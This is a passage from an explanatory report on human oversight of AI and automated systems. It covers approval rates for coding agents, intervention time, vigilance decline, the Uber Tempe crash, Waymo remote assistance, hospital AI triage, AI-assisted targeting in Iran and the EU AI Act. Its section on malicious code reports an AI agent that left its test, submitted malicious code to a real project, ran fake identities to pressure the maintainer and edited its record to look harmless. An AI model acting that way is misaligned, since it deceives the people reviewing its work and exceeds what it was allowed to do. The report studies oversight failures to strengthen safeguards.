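Anthropic also reports that users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval before starting a task. This is better evidence that something is wrong with the individual prompts, because it shows that users are willing to refuse. But there is no reason to expect bad plans to be as rare as dangerous commands. Users may also reject a plan because they prefer a different approach or forgot to mention a requirement, so the 39% doesn't measure the share of bad plans they catch either.

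The 97% covers only the requests that reached a person. Anthropic found that 62% of users had at some point turned off permission prompts, either entirely or for commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions began with prompts off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* found that this was the more common way for user review to fail. In 80 of the 290 reports, the user had let actions go ahead without a prompt. Some users accepted the risk to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session.

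Wu and colleagues obtained more direct evidence by asking developers how often they approved seven types of agent action without close review. For at least one type, 64% said they often did so. The share ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for connecting to the internet or to outside services. Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, the share who often approved at least one type without close review was nearly the same, at 61%. Developers who review the code carefully evidently do not always review the actions that lead to it as carefully, and some of those actions leave no trace in the code.

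Among developers who had heard of at least one security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. The difference persisted after Wu and colleagues controlled for how often and how long people had used agents. This does not show that learning about incidents makes people careless, because people who know more about agents may be more confident with them, or may just be more candid about their habits.

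These self-reports may understate the problem, because people cannot report lapses in oversight that they do not notice. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) found in a preliminary study of 12 people that users were often unaware of such lapses.

### Malicious code in an open-source project

In July 2026, human review stopped an AI agent that was trying to defeat it. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, was measuring how well several models could solve a cybersecurity challenge. It had deliberately given them internet access and disabled some of their safety filters. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes how one agent, running on Anthropic's Mythos 5, went outside the test and submitted malicious code to a real open-source software project. Anyone can propose a change to such a project, but the change takes effect only when a maintainer, one of the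 people responsible for the project, accepts it, so the maintainer was in the loop. The agent created fake identities to press for approval, but the maintainer refused. In October, a follow-up from AISI (2026) confirmed that the incident had caused no real-world harm.

SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026), drawing on Reuters reporting, describes how Sinan Can Demir, a student at the University of Texas at Dallas with no formal role in the matter, saw that the proposed code was malicious and warned the maintainer. Two accounts, both run by the agent, disputed the warning. Demir did not know they belonged to an AI and began to doubt his finding. He then ran the code in an isolated environment, used Anthropic's model Claude to help evaluate it, and confirmed that it was malicious. The maintainer agreed and closed the request.

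In this case, two people together had everything a reviewer needs. Demir knew enough to find the code suspicious. Running it in isolation produced evidence that did not depend on what its author wrote about it. This mattered a great deal because the agent had edited its earlier activity to look harmless, and one of its accounts claimed to have reviewed the code independently. The change could wait while Demir checked it, despite the pressure to accept it. Only the maintainer had the authority to refuse the change, and the maintainer did refuse it.

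Nobody had assigned Demir to check anything, so he was not an overseer in the narrower sense, and the project was lucky that he looked. AISI writes that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance, with no technical barrier that would reliably stop a more capable agent. The catch rate can't be estimated from a single success, since nobody knows how many similar submissions maintainers have accepted without noticing. The case does show that a person who investigates can stop a dangerous output even when the system is actively misleading them. In Anthropic's test, people rarely investigated when they had no particular reason to.

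### Where people still approve by hand

Anthropic still recommends that users themselves review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the systems a company's customers depend on. Its earlier post described the classifier as "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review" of such systems. This advice is consistent with the test results, because the 13.6% is an average for people working through routine prompts, and a specialist who expects trouble may do much better. Anthropic has not published a catch rate for such specialists.

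Some developers already divide their work this way. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a collection of customer stories published by Anthropic, describes two of them. Chad Kunsman, an engineer at the software company Gusto, uses the classifier for most tasks but checks each action by hand when a session touches production infrastructure. Kai Zhou, at the self-driving technology company Nuro, relies on the classifier when writing code but reads each of the agent's comments on colleagues' code before it goes out.

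This habit makes another of Anthropic's findings harder to interpret. The company used a model to grade the harm in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the classifier. But if users switch to manual approval for their most dangerous work, those sessions would contain more serious harm even if both methods prevented it equally well. The controlled test avoids this problem because the testers and the classifier judged the same commands.

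Claude Code now mostly does routine work without waiting for approval, so its users are then on the loop at most. It goes back to requesting approval if the classifier blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session.

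## Watching a running system and stepping in

A developer who no longer approves each of Claude Code's actions can still interrupt it, just as a radiologist can undo the CT tool's changes to the queue. Neither system waits for approval, so both people have to step in before harm is done.

### The time available to intervene

An intervention is a chain of events. A sign of trouble appears, the person notices it, works out what it means and decides what to do, and their action takes effect. If T is the time from the first visible sign to the harm, the intervention succeeds only if

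time to notice + time to understand + time to decide + time to take effect < T.

For a driver, T may be a few seconds. In March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, with a safety driver at the wheel. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the car came out of a curve 3.9 seconds before the impact, and an attentive driver would normally have seen the pedestrian from then on. Braking to a stop from 44 mph would have taken 2.1 seconds, which left about 1.9 seconds to notice her, understand, decide and hit the brake. That figure is cautious, because a braking car covers less ground than one at full speed in the same time. The car was 243 feet away and needed about 70 feet to stop, so the true margin was nearer 2.7 seconds. A driver who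 reacts in 1.5 seconds would have narrowly stopped in time.

A control-room operator usually has longer. Suppose a chemical tank will overflow 12 minutes after an alarm sounds. The operator takes one minute to pick out the alarm, four to find the stuck valve and one to decide to cut the inflow, and the shut-off takes three. That makes nine minutes, with three to spare. If the operator first has to spend four minutes on another alarm, the tank overflows. (These numbers are invented.)

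Someone supervising a software agent often doesn't have enough time to read its output and step in before it finishes. In Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, each user prompt led to around 10 actions and 2,400 words of output on average. Reading that much takes ten minutes at 240 words a minute, but in Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), the median time Claude Code worked before stopping was about 45 seconds. A command that deletes a folder may finish in less than a second, too fast for a person to stop it if they first see the problem when the command appears.

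Interruption is therefore better suited to problems that build up over many actions, such as an agent pursuing the wrong approach. A single destructive command needs an approval step, a block or a way to undo it. A way to undo an action also lengthens T, because the harm is not final until someone relies on the result. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of the actions agents took through its API were irreversible. The figure is rough because a model judged each action in isolation.

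### What the person needs

Keeping the chain short takes situation awareness, sustained attention, practice in taking over and a safe way to stop the system.

Situation awareness means knowing what the system is doing and what it will do next. A radiologist watching the queue has to see that the tool has moved a scan down, understand that it did so because it found no bleed, and foresee that the patient will now wait another forty minutes. Someone who lacks this picture when trouble starts has to use part of T to build it before they can act. Mitchell and colleagues describe how people lose this awareness when they go from taking part in the work to receiving information about it, which researchers call the out-of-the-loop problem. The problem is worst at handover, because the person has to take control of a situation they did not create.

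Taking over is also a physical or technical skill, and people who seldom use it get worse at it. Practice has to include the handover, when the person must find the controls and work out what the system was about to do.

Being able to stop a system is useful only if the system is safe once stopped. If the hospital switches off the CT tool's reordering, the scans can go back to their order of arrival. But a car that stops in a traffic lane may cause an accident, and an agent halted halfway through moving customer records may leave both databases incomplete. The person watching the system must also be able to tell when to stop it.

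### How attention declines

The British psychologist Norman Mackworth first measured the decline of attention in the 1940s, because radar operators on anti-submarine patrols were missing signals. His participants watched a pointer that moved one step around a blank clock face every second. Twelve times in each half-hour, it jumped twice the usual distance, and they had to press a key. They missed about 16% of the double jumps in the first half-hour and between 26% and 28% in each of the next three. Most of the decline therefore came early, and people who alternated half-hours of watching with half-hours of rest largely avoided it. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement, and still disagree about whether long watching exhausts attention or merely bores people.

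Mackworth's task was harder than most oversight because his signals were faint and meaningless, whereas a car drifting out of its lane is conspicuous. But it was easier in that the signals came 24 times an hour, while a modern automated system may run for weeks without a failure.

Attention also declines over longer periods as people get used to a system. In 2020, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reported a month-long trial with 20 drivers. By the end of the month, those using a system that steered and kept its distance from other traffic were more than twice as likely as at the start to show signs of disengagement, such as handling a phone. The trial was small, but its result is consistent with the lower catch rate among Anthropic's testers late in a session.

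The NTSB reviewed the evidence after the Tempe crash and concluded that people are very poor at monitoring automation for failures. It added that they are less likely to detect a failure when failures are rare, which is one cause of complacency. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, point to the work itself, which can be monotonous and remote from what the overseer trained to do.

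### The death in Tempe

Uber's safety drivers had to watch the road and the driving system, keep their hands just above the wheel and a foot just above the brake, record unusual events on a tablet, and take over in an emergency. The driver on duty on 18 March 2018 had completed Uber's three weeks of driver training, which included a closed course with motorised dummies as pedestrians. She had also completed the test route 73 times with the car driving itself. Shortly before 10 p.m., a woman pushing a bicycle began to cross the road where there was no crosswalk.

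| Seconds before impact | The driving system | The safety driver |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Detects the pedestrian but classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 3.9 | Tracks her without predicting her path | Could have seen her if attentive |
| 1.2 | Registers an imminent collision and holds back braking for one second | Looking down |
| About 1 | | Looks up |
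| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and begins to slow gently | |
| 0.02 | | Begins to steer |
| 0 | Hits the pedestrian at 39 mph | |

Uber's engineers included the one-second delay because they expected false alarms and did not want the car to brake violently for each one. The delay gave the driver time to take control. After the delay, the system would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision entirely, which was no longer possible. The design relied on the driver in emergencies that the software could not handle, but the alert came 0.2 seconds before impact, too late for anyone to react.

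Uber had also switched off the emergency braking that Volvo builds into the car, because its radar and Uber's might have interfered with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the pedestrian's path. Its braking system avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to below 10 mph in the other three, though the simulation assumed the sensors worked perfectly.

The driver's phone streamed a television show for the whole trip. She looked down towards it for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads, once for 26.5 seconds without a break. The NTSB found that the probable cause was her failure to monitor the road and the system because her phone distracted her. It also blamed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of its drivers and lack of measures against complacency, all of which it traced to an inadequate safety culture. Other factors it listed were the pedestrian's crossing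 away from a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of such tests.

Two of the company's decisions had made inattention more likely to go unnoticed. About five months earlier, it had replaced crews of two with a single driver, who had to record events as well as watch the road. It also had cameras facing the drivers but rarely reviewed the footage, and usually did so only after someone had reported a possible violation. Even so, it had caught 18 drivers breaking its phone rule between April 2017 and February 2018, so managers had reason to know that the problem went beyond one person.

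The NTSB calls the driver's distraction a typical effect of automation complacency. That seems to explain why she felt able to look away, but she had stopped trying to watch for long stretches, whereas the participants in Mackworth's experiments failed despite trying. Shorter shifts help people who are trying to watch, but do much less for those who have stopped. The NTSB also ruled out inexperience and lack of knowledge of the system as factors.

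When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put a second person back in the car and installed a camera that alerts both driver and supervisor if the driver looks away for several seconds. It also kept Volvo's emergency braking on and cut the maximum test speed from 45 to 25 mph. At 25 mph, with the same view of the road, a car would have taken 6.6 seconds to reach the pedestrian and 1.2 seconds to stop. By the NTSB's method, the driver would have had more than five seconds to react, nearly three times as long.

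### How many systems one person can supervise

Companies would like one person to supervise many systems. Robotics researchers call the possible number "fan-out" and estimate it as

N = (time a system can be left alone ÷ time each intervention takes) + 1.

Suppose a warehouse robot can run unattended for 20 minutes and then needs two minutes of help. While it runs, the supervisor can help ten other robots, so one person can look after 11.

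That is an upper limit because it assumes that the supervisor never rests, needs no time to work out what each robot has been doing, and gets requests for help one at a time. If both times vary at random around the same averages, a standard queueing calculation gives an average wait of just over four minutes before the supervisor can start helping a robot. With six robots instead of 11, the wait falls to about 1.3 minutes. A robot that has stopped in an empty aisle can wait that long, but if it is still moving, the wait uses up part of T.

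The formula fails when one event affects every system at once. If all 11 robots lose their map together, the last one waits 20 minutes. Averages from ordinary days don't reflect this risk, so an organisation has to staff for the worst shared failure it can foresee or make sure its systems can wait safely.

### Remote supervision of driverless cars

At the robotaxi company Waymo, the ratio is about 43 cars to each remote assistant. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 assistants on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars. If answering a request took 30 seconds, the formula would require each car to run for at least 21 minutes between requests. The real figure will differ because some cars are always off the road and some assistants handle emergencies instead. Nobody outside the company can calculate it. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators*,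 from a 2026 inquiry into seven companies, found that all seven refused to disclose how often their cars need human help.

One person can cover so many cars because Waymo's assistants answer questions from the car's software rather than watching the cars continuously. The software can reject their advice. Reuters' *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reports that Waymo told Congress it had never used remote staff to move its cars on US roads in normal operation, although some staff could move a stopped car forward at 2 mph. Tesla lets its remote staff drive at up to 10 mph, according to Markey's office.

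By the causal test, a remote assistant is in the loop when the car waits for an answer, and is hardly on the loop the rest of the time. This arrangement relies on the software to detect when it needs help. If the software makes a mistake with high confidence, it sends no request and the assistant doesn't get involved. In Santa Monica, a Waymo car braked from 17 mph but still hit a student, causing minor injuries. The actions that the NTSB attributes to the remote assistant, calling 911 and directing the car to the kerb, both came after the collision.

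The assistant can also make the mistake. According to the NTSB, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus in January 2026 and sent an assistant a question about whether the bus's signals were on. The assistant replied "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Nobody was hurt, and five other vehicles also passed the bus, but the Waymo had already stopped and might have stayed there without the assistant's answer. All seven companies had assured Markey's office that their software would ignore dangerous advice, and the office cites this case as a reason to doubt them.

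Markey's office emphasizes latency, the delay in the connection. The companies reported average one-way delays of roughly 100 to 300 milliseconds, and May Mobility reported a worst case of 500. Waymo's median is 150 milliseconds for assistants in the United States and 250 for those abroad. At 25 mph, a car travels about nine feet in 250 milliseconds. The delay matters a lot to someone steering the car, but much less to someone answering a request from a stopped car, because reading the scene takes far longer than sending the signal. If the assistant in the Austin case simply misread the picture, a perfect connection would not have changed the outcome, but the cause of the wrong answer is not yet public.

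Queues are a more serious problem. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals in one day. The software can treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but it sometimes requests confirmation first. Waymo (2025) acknowledged that a spike in these requests created a backlog and that the delayed answers added to congestion. If 43 cars shared one assistant, all sent requests at once, and each request took 30 seconds to answer, the last car would wait 21 minutes.

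Stopping is usually the safe response when a car cannot get help, but here it added to the problem because some stalled robotaxis blocked others. A commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society pointed out that clearing them may require moving particular cars first. An assistant who handles each request separately can't see that order. The self-driving safety expert Philip Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not appear to have failed, and called the episode an "operational management failure". The people who decided how many assistants to employ, and whether to keep the cars running during the power cut, were in command, and no individual assistant could have made up for those decisions.

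### Interrupting a software agent

Users of coding agents seem to move from approving to interrupting as they gain experience. Anthropic found that Claude Code users with fewer than 50 completed sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while those with about 750 did so in more than 40%. Over a similar range of experience, the share of turns (single stretches of work by the agent) that users interrupted rose from 5% to around 9%. Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, in which experienced users stop checking every step and intervene when something goes wrong.

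The figures fit that account but do not establish it. The Decoder, a technology news site, emphasised how little the interruption rate rose compared with the freedom users granted. Some of the rise may also come from users turning off approval of each action, because they can then no longer stop the agent by refusing and have to interrupt it instead. And people who reach 750 sessions may already have differed at the start from those who gave up after 20.

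Users' reasons for interrupting an agent are more informative about oversight than the interruption rate. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), or because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). Others had received enough help or wanted to do the next step themselves. Stopping a dangerous action is not among Anthropic's five most common reasons. Most interruptions therefore look like ordinary management of the work, and the data don't show what share of harmful actions users catch. A falling interruption rate is just as hard to interpret. Among Anthropic's own staff, interventions per session dropped from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

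Like Waymo's cars, Claude Code stops to request help. It does so more often than users interrupt it, and more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Users therefore don't have to watch constantly, but, as with the cars, an agent that registers no uncertainty carries on without asking. Anthropic cautions that the agent may not stop at the right moments. These figures all predate August 2026, when Anthropic made its classifier the default for most subscribers, so many new users now skip the stage of approving everything by hand.

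Expert users have the most to monitor. In Anthropic's study of expertise, a novice's prompt led to about five actions and 600 words of output, while an expert's led to 12 actions and 3,200 words, which would take 13 minutes to read. A developer who runs several agents at once can only sample what they produce.

The alternative is to review the agent's work afterwards, when there are more than seconds to do so, provided that someone can still undo it. Tedium is then a bigger problem than lack of time. In Faas and colleagues' workshops, psychologists and computer scientists had 20 minutes to check an AI system's grades for 82 student answers, or about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every one and found this ineffective and frustrating.

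*What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* followed eight university tutors who reviewed at least five conversations a week between students and an AI learning assistant. Over three months, they came to dislike the repetition and could not tell whether their corrections changed anything. A filter that let them choose which conversations to read made the work more stimulating, but they remained unsure of their influence. They had some reason to be, since the organisers used their feedback to update the assistant only once.

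## Deciding whether, where and how a system is used

People in command decide what an AI system may do and how much time and power everyone else has to check it. The tutors who reviewed the AI learning assistant could correct its answers, but the organisers were in command because they decided whether those corrections changed anything. The Waymo managers who decided how many remote assistants to employ were also in command.

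The hospital first decides whether to buy the CT tool. If it does, someone has to choose which patients the tool covers, the score above which it flags a scan, and whether it may only reorder the queue or also send out reports. Someone also decides which outputs a radiologist checks, how many scans each radiologist reads in a shift, and when to switch the tool off. Some of these decisions look like ordinary management. For example, a hospital that cuts the time for each draft report from three minutes to one has changed its oversight of the tool, though probably nobody will record the change as a decision about AI.

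### Who holds these powers

Command is usually divided among several people or bodies. In a hospital, a governance committee can restrict the tool and a clinical lead can suspend it, but management normally controls the staffing budget and the contract with the provider. In a public agency, an elected official or agency head typically approves a system, civil servants set its thresholds, and a council or parliament controls the money. In a company, executives and operations managers hold most of the powers, including the power over staffing that Uber's managers used when they replaced crews of two with a single safety driver.

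In an armed force, the defence ministry buys the system and decides how many staff check targets, while the commander of an operation sets the pace of that operation. An officer who approves targets one at a time is in the loop for each target but has no say over staffing or pace.

When several people share command, each may assume that another is dealing with a problem. Gaube and colleagues found this risk when they applied their framework to a hiring system with two designated overseers. By writing down who was responsible for what, they saw that each overseer could leave a decision to the other.

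### What people in command need

People in command need figures for the whole system, because individual overseers see too few errors to notice a pattern. The best tool in the Stockholm study missed 17 bleeds in 3,902 scans. If ten radiologists had shared those scans equally, each would have handled fewer than two of the misses on average. If a software update then doubled the miss rate, each would handle three or four, and would overlook some of them. Only someone who collects overrides, late diagnoses and complaints from the whole department is likely to notice the change.

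Error counts leave out some of the harm. Each scan the tool moves up the queue pushes others down, so a patient whose stroke involves no bleeding may wait longer even when every flag is correct. The people in command have to look at waiting times and talk to staff and patients to find such effects.

They also need authority over suppliers. A clinical lead who discovers that the tool's misses have doubled can do little if the contract gives the hospital no access to the tool's logs, or lets the provider install updates without notice. The hospital should be able to refuse an update or go back to the previous version. It also needs a way to work without the tool, because otherwise it cannot suspend the tool in practice.

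### Which cases a person should review

Kandikatla and Radeljić match the mode of oversight to the level of risk. They recommend a person in the loop for systems of high or medium risk and a person on the loop for those of low risk. This is a sensible start, but it ignores whether the person would catch the errors. A rule that takes this into account is to send a case to human review when

error probability × cost of the error × catch rate > cost of review.

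The left side is the harm that the review can be expected to prevent.

Suppose the hospital is considering whether the tool may report unflagged scans as normal by itself. In Stockholm, the best tool left 3,704 scans unflagged, and 17 of them showed a bleed, an error probability of 0.46%. The first reader found 10 of those 17 bleeds, a catch rate of 59%. Assume a missed bleed costs €20,000 and a review costs €20 of a radiologist's time. Both prices are invented, and many people would put the cost of a missed bleed far higher. Reviewing one unflagged scan is then worth 0.0046 × €20,000 × 0.59, or about €54, which is more than the €20 it costs, so a radiologist should review them all.

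But the first reader had not seen the tool's result. A radiologist who knows that the tool found nothing, and who has just read forty normal scans, may catch fewer bleeds. If the radiologist catches only 3 of the 17, the review is worth only €16 per scan and, under the rule, should not be done.

| Missed bleeds that reviewers find | Catch rate | Harm prevented | Cost of reviewing 3,704 scans |
|---|---|---|---|
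| 14 of 17 | 82% | €280,000 | €74,080 |
| 10 of 17 | 59% | €200,000 | €74,080 |
| 3 of 17 | 18% | €60,000 | €74,080 |

The unflagged scans in the last row are unsafe with or without review. Without it 17 patients have a missed bleed, and with it 14 still do. The rule only compares reviewing the tool's output with not reviewing it. People in command can instead forbid using the tool to report scans as normal, and have radiologists read those scans without seeing its output.

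They may be tempted to keep the weak review because it looks responsible. Kandikatla and Radeljić quote Ben Green's (2022) argument that policies of this kind legitimise governments' use of faulty algorithms, because people cannot do the oversight the policies require. Green would shift the main responsibility from individual overseers to institutions. The table supports part of that argument, since no radiologist can tell from one scan that the whole review is failing. But it doesn't show that human review is always futile, since if a missed bleed cost €200,000, the review would pay for itself even if radiologists found only one of the 17.

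The hospital could also use the tool's probability score to choose which unflagged scans to review. At a catch rate of 59%, a scan is worth reviewing if its chance of containing a missed bleed is above 0.17%, or about one in 590. Halving the catch rate doubles that threshold, so fewer scans qualify.

But the score comes from the tool, so a bleed that it misses with high confidence will go unreviewed. The hospital therefore has to re-read a random sample of the scans it skips. As a rule of thumb, if auditors re-read n scans and find no misses, they can be 95% confident that the true miss rate is below 3/n. Showing that the rate is below one in 590 would take about 1,800 re-reads with no misses.

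The rule also doesn't account for approval fatigue. Adding a thousand scans that barely qualify for review could make radiologists less careful with the rest, so whoever sets the threshold should also cap the number of reviews per shift.

### What passes between layers of oversight

Gaube and colleagues describe three layers of oversight. In the real-time layer, the radiologists check individual cases. In the systemic layer, people look for patterns across cases, and they can have the tool recalibrated or retrained, or change the task, staffing or organisation around it. In the compliance layer, people enforce regulations and contracts. A compliance officer can use patients' reports to demand that the provider retrain the tool. Most command powers belong to the systemic and compliance layers, though a safety officer who can only make recommendations is not in command.

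The real-time layer reports the problems it cannot fix, its overrides and the reasons for them. In return, it needs new thresholds, warnings about known faults and clear rules on when to intervene. The compliance layer needs records of incidents and the responses to them.

Information can get lost in either direction between the people who use a system and the people who decide how it is used. A radiologist who reports a wrong flag and never hears back may stop reporting, and a decision to exclude patients with recent brain surgery won't protect them if the night shift doesn't know about it. Separate layers of oversight give overseers some distance from the daily work, but they also create more points where a warning may not be passed on.

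### Targeting in the 2026 war on Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. O'Connor (2026) reports in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that they struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with the help of the Maven Smart System. Maven is a product of the US software company Palantir. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, it combined radar signals, satellite and drone images and electronic communications into one picture of the battlefield. It also identified the unit best placed to strike each target and proposed how to do it.

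A thousand targets in a day is one about every 86 seconds, but each review could take longer because reviews can run in parallel and planners can start before the first strike. Working around the clock, 21 teams could spend about 30 minutes on each target, while ten teams would have about 14 minutes. The time for each review therefore depends on the pace and the number of reviewers, both of which commanders decide. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that the time operators have to review targets is "exceedingly small", but the military has not published a figure.

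On that first day, US missiles hit an elementary school in the southern town of Minab. The research group Airwars has identified 157 of the dead by name, 123 of them children, according to its *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike*. Other counts differ slightly.

The most detailed account of the causes comes from a Bloomberg investigation, which cites officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon inquiry. Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, a newsletter article hostile to the US administration, summarises it. The headline is stronger than the findings, which describe several failures:

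- **Old records.** The school stood on land that had belonged to a military compound, and US databases still listed the whole site as military. Satellite images showed that walls and separate entrances had cut the school off from the base by 2017. An analyst noticed the changes by 2019 but recorded them in a system with no connection to the main intelligence database.
- **Staff cuts.** The Pentagon had cut the staff who work to prevent civilian harm by about 90%. The team at Central Command, which ran the operation, had gone from ten people to one, and no such specialist reviewed the Minab site.
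- **Speed and reliance on Maven.** Staff used Maven to do in minutes what had once taken hours. Some at Central Command reportedly expected it to point out old or inconsistent intelligence, which it did not do for Minab.

Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the site as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. After the strike, Palantir added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies that human reviewers have missed. The new functions don't contradict Palantir's denial, but they show that such a check was possible and that nobody had required it before the war.

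The Pentagon has not published its findings. KEYT, a US broadcaster, reports that investigators submitted them to Central Command in April, and that an official blamed the later delay on failures that went back years and needed further examination. In October, Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) cited a different explanation from Bloomberg, that advisers to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, had told staff the report would not be released until after the 3 November elections at the earliest. O'Connor found it still unreleased on 26 November. The public therefore doesn't know who reviewed the Minab target, how long they had, what Maven showed them or whether anyone asked for newer images.

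### Whose failures they were

Most of the reported failures were failures of command. The analyst who noticed the school did what an overseer should do, but the warning was lost between two databases. Reviewers in February could not have fixed that problem, restored the specialist team or slowed the campaign. It also seems that no one had decided who should check the age of the intelligence. Palantir considered this the military's job, while some military staff were relying on Maven to do it.

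The case against the individual reviewers is weaker, at least on the public evidence. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* notes that people working from outdated information would have had little reason to doubt the target unless they compared new satellite images with old ones. It is unclear whether anyone asked for that comparison. If a reviewer had time to ask for it and didn't, or dismissed a direct warning, they share the blame. O'Connor writes that press reports mention "ignored warnings", but without the Pentagon's report, outsiders can't tell whether these warnings reached the people approving targets or were the same note from 2019.

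Semafor's sources blame humans, not AI, and the law professor Rebecca Crootof similarly blames the Pentagon. *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) compares Minab with mistaken US strikes in Afghanistan in 2015 and 2021. The comparison shows that the military could make this kind of error without Maven. Maven may still have made a difference, because a system that speeds up targeting also increases the number of old records people act on in a day.

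A more accurate image classifier would probably not have helped either, because the reported problem at Minab was a record of what the building was for. Air Force Times cites Pentagon figures, published in 2024, showing that Maven identified objects with about 60% accuracy, compared with 84% for human analysts. Maven may have improved since.

Retired general David Petraeus, who was not part of the inquiry, has said he believes a human made the final decision to strike, according to EconoTimes. If he is right, the strike on the school had a person in the loop, but that person's approval did not make up for what had gone wrong earlier and at higher levels of command.

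### Suspending a system

The campaign continued after the strike and had reached 13,000 targets by the end of the first month. In March, the Pentagon made Maven a formal programme, which gave it long-term status. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a commentary, criticises the lack of a rule requiring the military to pause and commission an independent audit after grave harm to civilians. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is that nobody checks an operation's results afterwards. Without that check, commanders cannot know whether a tool is making things better or worse.

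A rule for suspension is easier to apply if people agree on it before anything goes wrong. If the CT tool normally misses 17 bleeds in 3,902 scans, chance alone will sometimes produce 20 or 22 misses. The hospital could decide to suspend the tool if an audit of the next 3,902 scans finds 26 or more. The audit would reach that number only about once in 40 times if the miss rate were unchanged, but more than nine times in ten if it had doubled. Because waiting for the full audit would expose many patients to a tool that may have become less accurate, the rule would also need earlier checks and a separate trigger for a single grave error.

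Amsterdam developed a model called Smart Check to select benefit applications for investigation, and hoped it would be fairer than its caseworkers. *Inside Amsterdam's high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI* (Guo, Geiger and Braun, 2025) reports that an early version wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants more often than Dutch ones, so the developers adjusted the training data. In a live pilot in 2023, the model instead wrongly flagged Dutch applicants and women more often. It was also no better than the caseworkers at finding applications that deserved investigation. The city ended the pilot because of these results.

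No caseworker could have discovered this bias from individual files, because each wrong flag would look like an ordinary mistake. It appeared only when the city compared groups across many applications. The city was also able to stop because Smart Check was still a pilot and caseworkers were still assessing applications the old way. The old way was not necessarily fair, and doubts about it were one reason for trying a model.

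Stopping is harder once an organisation has cut staff because the system does part of their work. If the CT tool had been reporting the 3,704 unflagged scans by itself, switching it off would leave radiologists to read them all, which would take 185 hours at three minutes each. The hospital can reduce this extra work by suspending the tool only for the patients or diagnoses where it fails, if it can identify these from the data. Otherwise it has to keep enough radiologists available to take over all of the tool's work, and switch the tool off for an occasional planned shift to test whether they can.

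## What the law requires of overseers and their training

From August 2028, the European Union's AI Act will require a hospital to suspend a new CT tool if it has reason to think the tool is dangerous. This 2024 regulation applies its strictest rules to "high-risk" systems, such as those that help to diagnose patients, select job applicants or assess benefit claims. Its oversight rules bind organisations, not the overseers themselves. Providers must build systems that people can oversee, and deployers must appoint suitable people to oversee them.

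### Five abilities

The European Commission's *Article 14*, from the consolidated text of the Act as of 27 July 2026, sets out the provider's duties. People must be able to oversee a high-risk system effectively while it is in use. The provider must supply the system in a way that enables overseers to do five things, "as appropriate and proportionate".

| What the overseer must be able to do | In the CT example |
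|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for faults | The radiologist knows which normal anatomy the tool tends to mark as a bleed, and can see when a scan never reached its server. |
| Remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output | The radiologist knows that a missing flag can make a thin bleed easier to overlook. |
| Interpret its output correctly | The radiologist knows how often a score of 98% turns out to be right. |
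| Decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output | The radiologist reads a scan unaided or rejects a false flag. |
| Intervene in its operation, or halt it in a safe state | The radiologist switches off the reordering, and the scans go back to their order of arrival. |

Article 14 uses the term "automation bias" for the tendency in the second row. It does not use "in the loop", "on the loop" or "in command", and the five abilities apply in any mode. A radiologist who must sign each draft uses the fourth ability by refusing to sign, and one who watches the queue uses it by moving a scan back. A deployer cannot comply just by adding an approval step, because the person who approves also needs the other abilities.

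The provider can build an oversight measure into the system, specify one for the deployer to carry out, or do both. A button that switches off the reordering is a built-in measure. A limit on how many drafts each radiologist reviews in a shift is a measure the hospital has to carry out, but the provider must specify it before selling the tool.

Deployers must follow the instructions for use, so if the instructions called for three minutes of review per draft, a hospital that allowed only one would arguably be breaking the law. But the provider has little commercial reason to write such an instruction, because slower review makes the tool less attractive to buyers.

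### Two people for a biometric match

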